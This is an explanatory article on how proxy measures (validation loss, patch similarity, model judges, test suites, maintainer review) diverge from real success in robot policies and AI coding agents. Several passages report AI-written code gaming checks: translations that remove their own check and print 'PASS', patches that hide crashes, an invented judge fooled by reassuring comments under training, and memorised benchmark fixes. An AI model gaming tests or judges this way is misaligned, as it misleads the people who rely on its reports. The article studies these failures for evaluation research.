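Developers often stop training when the validation loss stops falling, since a rise usually means overfitting. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the validation loss was lowest at the first of ten checkpoints. By the end of training it had risen to 2 to 5 times that level, while the action error had stayed about the same or fallen by up to 29 per cent.

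Cowling's explanation is that the loss doesn't measure the movement the arm finally makes. These policies learn by removing random noise that the training procedure adds to demonstrated movements. The loss scores individual noise-removal steps at every noise level, but the robot carries out the result of many steps in sequence. After long training, the policy pulls noisy movements strongly towards ones it has memorised. On a new demonstration, many individual steps are then confidently wrong, even though the sequence ends in a suitable movement.

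Cowling tested only the final checkpoints on the robot, so these results don't show whether success kept improving along with the action error. Kripner and Straka (2026) used a simulator in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, so they could test many more checkpoints. They trained π0.5 to move a chess king between two named squares and ran 1,000 trials of each model.

With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates. By the end of training, it had more than doubled, while the success rate had risen from zero to 10 per cent. No model with fewer than about 4,000 updates succeeded, so a developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have chosen one that never completed the task.

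Action error fell throughout training, but it could not be used to tell good models from bad ones. After about 79,000 updates, it was between 22 and 24 millimetres for all five dataset sizes, while success ranged from 8 to 48 per cent. Action error was a worse proxy here than in Cowling's results, where it at least reflected the amount of data.

However, the measurements don't come from exactly the same models. Kripner and Straka measured success after a short final phase in which training made smaller and smaller adjustments, but they measured loss and action error without that phase. With 10,000 demonstrations, the phase raised success from 49 to 60 per cent for the same total number of updates, so it may account for some of the mismatch. The checkpoint with the lowest loss is still a poor choice, because the models that had the final phase also failed every trial at that stage.

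### What a correlation can't settle

The robot results show how a third factor can produce a strong correlation. If two quantities are connected only through the amount of data, and the relationships are linear, then

r(error, success) = r(error, data) × r(data, success)

In Cowling's study, the rank correlation between action error and the number of demonstrations was between −0.95 and −0.99. If the correlation between the number of demonstrations and success were 0.9, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.87 between error and success. A developer therefore can't rely on that correlation to choose between policies trained on the same demonstrations.

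Action error and success improved together within each kind of policy, but comparing error between kinds can mislead, because the policies with the lowest errors were among the least successful. A correlation calculated over all the checkpoints would depend on how many of each kind the researcher included. A correlation is useful for a decision only if both involve the same kind of comparison, such as between checkpoints of one run or between models trained on different data.

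A correlation between loss and task success also does not predict what will happen when a developer deliberately lowers the loss, because the effect on success depends on how the loss is lowered. Adding demonstrations reduced the robot's action error and made it more successful. Reducing weight decay from 0.3 to 0.1 lowered a language model's loss but made it worse at reasoning after further training. Cutting the pauses from the demonstrations raised the robot's success rate from 5 to 49 per cent without improving the measured error, so Cowling could discover the benefit only by making the change and running the robot again.

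## Code changes judged by how they look and by what they do

Running a patch takes far less time than running a robot arm, but someone must first install the program and its dependencies and write tests that would reveal the fault. Developers therefore often judge from the text alone whether a patch is plausible. In research on automatic program repair, a *plausible patch* is one that passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. In ordinary speech, it is one that looks right. A patch that only adds an hour on 29 March may pass a calendar program's only relevant test but look absurd, while a patch with one wrong character may look fine and crash. From here on, "plausible" has its ordinary meaning.

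### Similarity to a known fix

The simplest check compares the patch with a programmer's fix for the same fault. Python's difflib library finds the longest stretch of characters that the two texts share, then repeats the search on either side of it. If the matching stretches contain M characters and the two texts have T characters in total, the similarity is 2M/T, which ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose the calendar should show years as two digits, and the human fix is `"%02d" % (year % 100)`. This takes the remainder after dividing the year by 100 and prints it with two digits. Here are two other patches:

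| Patch | Matching characters | Characters in both texts | Similarity | Output for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"%02d" % (year % 10)` | 20 | 41 | 0.98 | 06 |
| `str(year)[-2:]` | 6 | 35 | 0.34 | 26 |

The near-copy is missing a zero, which makes it wrong for nine years in ten. The other patch takes the last two characters of the year, which works from year 10 onwards.

OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early code-writing model, found that programs that didn't work often scored higher than programs that did on BLEU, a similarity score that counts the short sequences of words two texts share. The human fix can also be a poor standard of comparison. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, a benchmark of 1,000 security flaws, point out that developers often mix a fix with unrelated edits. A patch that repairs only the flaw then scores as less similar because it leaves out those edits.

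### Resemblance as a reward

In 2025 similarity returned as a training reward, mainly because it can be computed without running the code. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 model on bug reports from public software projects. The reward was −1 for an edit in the wrong format and otherwise the edit's difflib similarity to the fix the project had adopted.

They tested the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults that grades each patch by running the project's tests. In this comparison, each model received the files that needed changing and submitted one patch per fault:

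| Model | Correct format | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Original, majority vote over 20 attempts | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Fine-tuned on worked examples | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained on similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the gain over the original model probably comes from better formatting. But the model trained with the similarity reward also learned something about repair, since it fixed more faults than the fine-tuned model, whose formatting was slightly better. The paper's headline result of 41.0 per cent is less useful here because it involved generating 500 patches per fault and running tests to choose among them.

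One reason such a crude measure can work as a reward is that it gives partial credit. When Wei, Duchenne and colleagues rewarded only exact copies of the human fix, the average reward stayed close to zero and the model learned less. With partial credit, an attempt that edits the right lines will usually score above one that edits the wrong file, even if neither works. This helps while most attempts are far from correct, but is less useful for choosing between `% 10` and `% 100`. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues acknowledge that the reward also discourages correct fixes that look different from the human one.

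Later work has mostly tried to replace the text comparison. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA models, notes that the need to run patches had limited earlier training sets to about 10,000 faults. Its reward is still computed without running patches, but uses a language model to judge how similar the two patches are in meaning. This worked better than text similarity, which was unreliable at scores below 0.5. The reward is also zero if the model returns the original code unchanged, so it can't get credit for similarity without making a change.

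The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends running patches whenever possible and falling back on similarity to the human fix for security patches that developers can't test. This may be unavoidable, but it is risky, because a security patch can match the human fix almost exactly and still leave the program open to attack.

### How probable is the patch?

A language model can also score a patch without a known fix to compare it with, using the probability it assigns to the patch's text given the bug report and the surrounding code. This score is the same average loss per token that developers use to compare models.

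A model's average loss per token can make a wrong line of code look better than a correct one. Suppose a wrong line has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90 per cent. Its average loss is 0.11. A correct line with nine such tokens and one at 5 per cent has an average loss of 0.39, even though the unlikely token may be the one that fixes the fault. Familiar code is often correct because programmers mostly publish code that works, but it may already have failed where a fault needs fixing.

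A model may still show this preference for the familiar when asked for an explicit verdict. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that model judges favour text with low perplexity.

### Asking a model for a verdict

The accuracy of a model judge depends heavily on what it can read besides the patch. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, took 200 patches that a coding agent had written for SWE-bench Verified, half of them correct according to the tests. The judge had to decide whether each patch would give the same test results as the human fix, without running the program or its tests. They used two Anthropic models as judges:

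| What the judge did | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the fault report and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Also read the changed files in full | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Explored the whole program and its tests | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Explored them and followed a set form of argument | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Text similarity reached 73 per cent, while guessing would get 50 per cent. The 73 per cent overstates how well it works, because Ugare and Chandra chose the cut-off that worked best on these same patches.

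Access to the tests can't explain most of the improvement. With Opus 4.5, exploring the program and its tests worked no better than reading the changed files. The larger gain came from a set form of argument. The judge had to state what each patch changed, trace every relevant test through the code, and either name a test that would give different results or explain why none existed. This took about 38 steps per patch instead of 20.

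One pair of patches for Django, a web framework, shows what the extra work can catch. Both were meant to print early years with two digits:

`return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`

`return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`

With Python's built-in `format` function, both lines would turn the year 476 into 76, and a judge that reasoned freely concluded they were equivalent. But the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so the first line crashes. The judge that had to trace the code found this definition. Even so, Opus 4.5 was wrong about 14 of the 200 patches. Sometimes it assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed an outside library's behaviour from its names, or noticed a real difference and dismissed it.

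In this experiment the judge always had a correct fix for comparison. That is realistic when training on old faults, but nobody has such a fix for a new one. Li tested the harder case with 250 faults from SWE-bench Verified and patches from 35 public versions of a coding agent. The judges saw only the project's name, the fault report and the patch. The table gives the median across the 35 versions:

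| Judge | Accepted patches that failed the tests | Rejected patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

On a balanced set, these rates would give an accuracy of roughly 60 to 69 per cent. The studies used different judges and different agents, so the lack of a reference fix may not explain the whole drop from 80 per cent or more.

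The tests are an imperfect reference too. Li gave another model the human fix and the project's test changes, and that model disputed the test result for 23 per cent of the sampled patches that had failed the tests but been accepted by most judges. Adjusting for such disputes lowered the average rate of false passes by only 2 to 4 points. Verdicts also vary by chance. When the same judges reread 100 patches, they gave the same answer for 86 to 91 of them. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that verdicts on code also depend on the model, the task format and the prompt wording.

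The harm from these errors depends on how many patches work. If 70 patches in 100 work, a judge with GPT-6 Sol's error rates accepts about 54 working patches and 12 broken ones, so 18 per cent of what it accepts is broken. If only 20 work, it accepts about 16 working patches and 32 broken ones, so two thirds of what it accepts is broken.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues also tried a model judge on security patches and found both false positives and false negatives. It missed syntax errors and was often misled by superficial similarity to the human fix. They instead ran attacks and ordinary tests, which they had prepared for 230 of the flaws. The best system repaired 53 flaws by that standard.

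A model judge can do much better than this. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of operating system kernel crashes, compared its model judge with manual assessments of agents' patches and found an accuracy of about 90 per cent. No single accuracy figure applies to all model judges, because these studies differ in what the judge reads, which patches it reads and what counts as correct.

### When reading beats running

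Reading a code change can catch an obvious fault that the available run doesn't reveal. In the crash benchmark, some patches returned early, before the program reached the point where it used to crash. Others replaced an error with a valid value, which hid the problem. Either kind of patch would pass a rerun of the input that had caused the crash, even though the cause was still there.

Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *More with Less*, found many such cases among scientific programs that language models had translated from one parallel programming system to another. A simple check accepted a translation if it ran to the end without an error code and didn't print the word "FAIL". It accepted about 700 of 999 translations. A model that read the source program and the output of the run then rejected 117 of these:

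| Reason for rejection | Translations |
|---|---|
| Placeholder instead of the real calculation | 31 |
| Numerical error | 28 |
| Program's own check removed or skipped | 25 |
| Wrong parameter | 12 |
| Indexing or memory error | 9 |
| Error in random numbers | 4 |
| Main calculation never ran | 2 |
| Other | 6 |

Checking for an error code could not have found two serious failures. One program filled its output with zeros, and another printed "PASS" after the translation had removed the comparison that should have determined the result.

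But the reader had the run's output as well as the code, so this is evidence for combining reading with running. A stricter run that compared the numbers with the original program's would probably have caught many of the same errors. Shen and colleagues report that the reader's median confidence was 0.95, but this is the model's own estimate and doesn't establish how many of the 117 rejections were right.

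Model judges have also done well at selecting training data. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions to programming problems. In some runs they kept solutions that passed tests written by another model, and in others they kept solutions that GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged correct without running them. Models trained on the judges' selections did about as well as those trained on solutions filtered with the richer tests, and better than those trained on solutions filtered with basic tests.

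Reading can therefore be an adequate filter, and it saves running every solution. The result is less surprising because the judges were compared with weak tests. Experts examined 300 sets of the basic tests and considered only 21 per cent both correct and complete, and almost half of the solutions that failed these tests passed tests written by junior experts. The quality of the trained model was also a fairly insensitive measure of the filter. When Gureja and colleagues trained a model on solutions that nearly always failed their tests, it scored only 3 points lower than one trained on mostly correct solutions to the same problems.

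Running the code is more reliable when the result depends on code elsewhere, an outside library or exact numbers, as in the Django case. Reading it is more useful when tests are missing or narrow, or when the patch plainly avoids the problem. Because the two methods miss different errors, it makes sense to use both. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that does. A repair agent works until its patch passes the tests, then a model judge looks for fixes that pass in an inappropriate way, and a human engineer makes the final decision. In trials, engineers agreed with the judge on 87 per cent of the fixes it marked as low-quality, but this figure does not measure how many bad fixes it missed.

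In the invented batch of calendar patches, the maintainer would accept 45 of the 70 that passed the tests. A judge with GPT-6 Sol's error rates would keep 35 of those 45 and 10 of the other 25, raising the acceptable share from 64 to 78 per cent but discarding 10 good patches. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the tests have already removed the easiest failures and the remaining patches should be harder to judge.

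### Training against the judge

Ugare and Chandra suggest that a model that judges patches with 93 per cent accuracy is close to reliable enough to replace test runs as the source of a training reward. But they measured that accuracy on patches from an agent that had not been trained to satisfy the judge. Such training would change the patches the agent writes, so the judge's accuracy on them could be different.

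Take an invented judge that accepts every correct patch and rejects nearly every wrong one. Its only weakness is a reassuring comment that says the patch handles all special cases, which always gets a wrong patch accepted. Out of 1,000 patches:

| | Correct | Wrong and rejected | Wrong and accepted | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 490 | 10 | 99% |
| After training | 300 | 100 | 600 | 40% |

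The judge did not change during training. Training rewarded the ten patches with the comment as much as the correct ones, and writing the comment was easier than fixing faults. Acceptance rose from 51 to 90 per cent, while the share of correct patches fell from 50 to 30 per cent. A test of the judge before training would have found one error in a hundred.

Gureja and colleagues selected training data only once, which applies much less of this pressure. The solutions already existed, and the models that wrote them received no reward for convincing the judge. The experiments by Gao and colleagues with learned reward models, and those with deliberately biased judges, show the effects repeated training can have on other kinds of text, and there is no reason to expect code to be unaffected.

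Only an exact copy of the human fix gets the highest possible similarity score, so a model that maximised this score would produce working code. A judge lacks this advantage because it may give its highest score to a patch that doesn't work. In practice, though, a model rarely gets near an exact copy, and it can still learn to produce patches that resemble the fix but don't work.

Li's results suggest that a judge can become less accurate even when nobody trains against it. On the same faults, all three judges accepted failed patches more often when more capable agents wrote them, with a difference of 21 to 26 points between the better and worse halves of the 35 versions. The pattern also appeared among eight versions of OpenHands, a different coding agent. Stronger agents may write wrong patches that look more like correct ones, but Li compared existing agents and did not establish the cause.

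Measuring the judge's errors once and correcting for them is therefore unreliable. Li tried this on 20 pairs of older and newer agent versions, using each judge's error rates on the older version to correct its score for the newer one. The correction made the estimated improvement less accurate in 59 of the 60 comparisons and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

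## What passing the tests shows about software work

Test results are a proxy, so several groups have regraded passing patches against a stricter standard, mostly on SWE-bench and similar benchmarks.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report faults there as *issues*. Programmers submit fixes as *pull requests*, which the maintainers may *merge* into the program. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after applying each fix and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

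An agent gets the issue text and the program as it was before the human fix, but not the tests. A script then applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. Some of them failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the fault is gone. The others, of which the median task has 51, passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken something else. A patch succeeds only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks with a successful patch. In 2023 the best model scored 1.96 per cent.

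The programmers who wrote the tests wanted to confirm one fix and had no reason to check that the tests would fail every wrong patch or pass every correct one. A SWE-bench score can therefore include both false passes and false fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an early attempt to remove bad tasks. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

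### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers working on automatic program repair encountered false passes long before language models could write patches. GenProg, RSRepair and AE generated many small changes to a faulty program and kept those that passed its tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches previously reported for these systems in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Because of experimental errors, most of the patches didn't even produce the right output for the inputs in the tests. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong and had the same effect as a single change that deletes functionality. If a feature crashes on one input, removing the feature stops the crash, and the tests still pass if none of them checks that the feature works.

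*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit covering work from the early systems to coding agents, reports that in one of those experiments the patched program helped run its own tests. The program was the PHP interpreter, which runs code written in PHP, so a patch could affect the testing meant to check it. The audit also cites a study by Long and Rinard in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When a repair system accepted one of the first patches to pass, giving it more possible patches to search made it find fewer correct repairs.

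Coding agents now write far better patches than they used to, but tests still miss many of their mistakes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The model wrote tests for relevant lines of code that no test had run. It also wrote deliberately faulty versions of the human fix that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. Yu and colleagues reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents. Of these, 2,184 (19.8 per cent) failed the new tests.

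In one of these tasks, Django had to give a database program a password through a function that accepts only text. The human-written fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Of 100 rejected patches examined by hand, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed related ones.

The new tests lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent and moved it from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues checked the new tests for all 500 tasks and rewrote those for 53 tasks, which had required details of the human fix that another correct fix might not share. If they had left those 53 tasks out instead, the new tests would have rejected 15.2 per cent of the patches.

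Other attempts give very different figures. An earlier project, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that 26.8 per cent of passing patches failed extra tests that a model wrote to distinguish each patch from the human fix. A patch can differ harmlessly from the human fix, so that figure may include some good patches. The measured share of false passes depends on how thoroughly the patches are checked and what counts as a mistake.

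### What maintainers would merge

In a March 2026 study, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. For example, if maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50 per cent. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

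The average gap between the test score and the maintainers' verdict was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Together, these two figures imply roughly the following averages:

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| After adjustment | 57.6% | 22.7/0.68 = 33.4% | 24.2 points |

On these averages, maintainers accepted about 39 per cent of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68 per cent of the human ones.

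The adjustment assumes that whatever led maintainers to reject a third of the human patches affects AI patches in the same proportion. The 68 per cent baseline comes from only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points. The adjusted gap would still be large one standard error either way, at about 20 points with a baseline of 61 per cent and about 27 with 75 per cent. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty.

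Many of the rejected patches did fix the fault. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't resolve the issue, broke other code, or had poor code quality, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to resolve the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, many test failures were replaced by patches whose only problem was quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. The strengthened tests checked only behaviour, which helps to explain why maintainers rejected a much larger share of passing patches than those tests did.

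Maintainers' fussiness about final details can't explain the whole gap. METR also used a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to something they would merge. About 85 per cent of the human patches met that standard, but the AI patches' success rate was still 23.8 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests, without any adjustment.

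The gap between the test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate may be growing, but METR calls the evidence weak. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn it reversed. The gap can also grow without passing patches getting worse. If maintainers always accepted 39 per cent of passing patches, a rise in the test score from 40 to 70 per cent would widen the unadjusted gap from 24 to 43 points.

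METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after review. METR also thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers couldn't run the tests and may have recognised some of the human patches, but they also ignored the usual rule that a patch should come with its own tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different for current models.

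### Stopping the crash without fixing the bug

Many benchmarks for security patches use a narrower check than SWE-bench does. They run the one input known to crash the program and see whether the program still crashes. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compared this check with a better one on 112 real bugs from 84 projects. For each bug, the project's developers had added new tests with their fix.

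| Model | Crash stopped | Older tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped 101 of the 112 crashes, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' new tests. The older tests were little help in finding these 33, since nearly every patch passed the older tests.

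For example, PHP's `range` function, which makes a list of values between two limits, used to crash on `range(9.9, [])`, where the second limit is an empty list. One possible patch raises an error unless both limits are text. That stops the crash and passes all of PHP's older tests, but it also breaks `range(9.9, '0')`, a mix of number and text that PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' fix keeps that call working, and their new test checks for it.

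From the oldest model to the newest, the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose by 16.9 points, which looks like more than the marginal improvement Le and colleagues describe. The share that stopped the crash rose by 12.5 points, so the gap between the two narrowed from 33.9 to 29.5 points. Each model was run only once, so this small narrowing could be chance. The results fit a large, fairly steady error better than they fit divergence.

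The gap between stopping a crash and passing the developers' tests grew when the agent learned more about the check. Le and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 bugs in Go programs and showed the agent the code that triggered each bug. The share of crashes it stopped rose from 69.4 to 95.2 per cent, while the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9 to 48.4 per cent, so the gap widened from 27.5 to 46.8 points. A benchmark's score can therefore depend heavily on what its designers tell the agent, even when the model stays the same.

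The developers' tests are also imperfect. Some may pass only fixes that follow the developers' own design. The study also covers only projects that added tests with their fixes, which are probably better maintained than most. The grading process can fail too. In one case, an agent wrote a correct fix and updated a test file to match. The grader then couldn't add the developers' tests to that file and recorded the fix as a failure. Le and colleagues report that such clashes can affect about 32 per cent of cases in a run. In their main experiments, they avoided the problem by restoring the original test files before grading.

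### Code that has to be extended later

A maintainer also has to consider how easy the program will be to change, which tests of the current version don't measure. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent receives new requirements and must extend the code it wrote earlier, without seeing the tests. One problem asks for a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add other programming languages. An agent that has written Python-specific rules throughout the program will have a lot to rewrite.

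Orlanski and colleagues measure decay partly by *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. They count the independent paths through each function and give it a weight:

weight = number of paths × √(number of lines)

Erosion is the share of the total weight that is in functions with more than 10 paths. For example, ten functions with 4 paths and 9 lines each have a combined weight of 120. One function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 200, so erosion is 200/320, or 63 per cent. Erosion rises if the agent keeps adding special cases to the big function instead of splitting it up.

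Erosion increased in 77 per cent of runs across 15 models, compared with 53 per cent of the histories of 473 human-written Python projects. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the human ones. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The speed of decay is harder to compare because one stage of a problem and one sampled change in a project's history involve different amounts of work.

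The tests detected only part of this decay. From the first stage to the last, the average number of complicated functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7, while the pass rate on the most detailed tests of what the program does fell only from 62.7 to 57.7 per cent. Code can therefore decay while most of its tests still pass. But these programs also had plenty of ordinary faults. The pass rate on tests of error handling fell by 18 points, and no agent completed a whole problem. The best agent, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8 per cent of stages.

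Erosion is itself a proxy, since it doesn't directly measure how hard the next change will be. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid wordy and over-complicated code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. For most models, such instructions improved the initial code but didn't stop it from getting worse.

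### Tests that reject good patches

Correct patches that fail the tests are harder to identify than wrong patches that pass them. A single input that makes a passing patch misbehave is good evidence against the patch, but when a patch fails a test, either one may be wrong, and someone has to read the issue to decide which.

For its audit in February 2026, OpenAI selected 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them:

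| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working fix fails if it gives the function another name. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The agent reads about only one of them, but the tests check all three.

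OpenAI found flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks it audited, but it had chosen tasks that a model kept failing. Tests that reject good patches are one reason for failing, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks (0.594 × 138), or 16.4 per cent of all 500. This is a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362. If no fair attempt could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent. The best reported score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months, so it was already close to that limit.

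*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) later examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It used two language models to review each issue and its tests, and flagged a task if both predicted that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method found 89 per cent of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the others. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23 per cent. The top 30 agents solved an average of 31 per cent of the flagged tasks and 88 per cent of the rest.

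Flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests and then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests. Of these, 61 per cent passed. But loosening a good test also makes more patches pass. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches passed, and most of the newly passing patches they inspected were incomplete. Counting every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each agent's total, with a median of 45, or 9 points, but the real increase is probably smaller.

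METR found far fewer false fails. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. With so few tasks, the true share of tasks with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as about 19 per cent. Maintainers also apply a different standard, because they may turn down a working patch for its style. For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, so the result slightly overstates the gap if they would have accepted some.

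### When the errors go both ways

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks in several programming languages. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. By July the company had audited this benchmark too and withdrawn its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). A review by five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1 per cent).

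The tests were too strict in some of the broken tasks and too lenient in others. Harder tasks don't seem to have better tests. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

With errors in both directions, agents of very different quality can get the same score. Here are two invented agents on 100 tasks:

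| Tests | Tasks | Agent A passes | Agent A solves | Agent B passes | Agent B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Too lenient | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Too strict | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 72 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose agents A and B both score 80 per cent on 100 tasks. Agent B solves every task but fails the 20 with strict tests because its fixes don't use the names those tests expect. Agent A solves fewer tasks, but it has seen some of the original fixes and knows which names to use. Training agent B on these results would discourage 20 good patches.

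The two kinds of error can also partly cancel out in an average score. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the scores of the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 14.6 points, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise a typical score by up to 9 points. If both corrections were right, a typical agent's score would be only about 6 points too high, but around 24 per cent of the individual grades would be wrong.

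Even allowing for these problems, the improvement on SWE-Bench Pro is large. The engineers found 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482 others. The later score of 80.3 per cent is 587 passes, so even if that model passed all 249 broken tasks, it also passed 338 of the others, or 70 per cent. The earlier score of 23.3 per cent is 170 passes, so even if none of those were on broken tasks, that model passed only 35 per cent of the others. On these worst-case assumptions, the pass rate on the 482 tasks still almost doubled. Some of them may have flaws that the filter missed, but a great many would have to be flawed to explain a difference this large.

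Small differences in score are less reliable than large ones. The top five agents on SWE-bench Verified were within 2.4 points of each other, and all five changed rank when Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests. The order of all 30 agents stayed broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82. A buyer can reasonably conclude that an agent scoring 80 per cent is better than one scoring 40, but not that it is better than one scoring 78.

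The audit found only 482 sound tasks, but there were 587 passes, so at least 105 passes were on broken tasks. The engineers named lenient tests as the main flaw in about 69 tasks. That leaves at least about 36 passes on tasks with a different main flaw, such as tests that require something the description leaves out. A model may guess the missing detail from the surrounding code, or the answer may have been in its training data.

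### Leaked solutions

SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so the bugs and their fixes appear in the text that companies collect to train models. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, which the model could have learned only from later documents.

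OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 prompted them about every task, over as many as 15 exchanges, and another model checked that its prompts didn't reveal too much. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini wrote the correct change to a rule for usernames, including the line numbers. These results are strong evidence that the solutions had leaked into all three companies' training data, but they don't measure how many points the leaks added to the models' scores.

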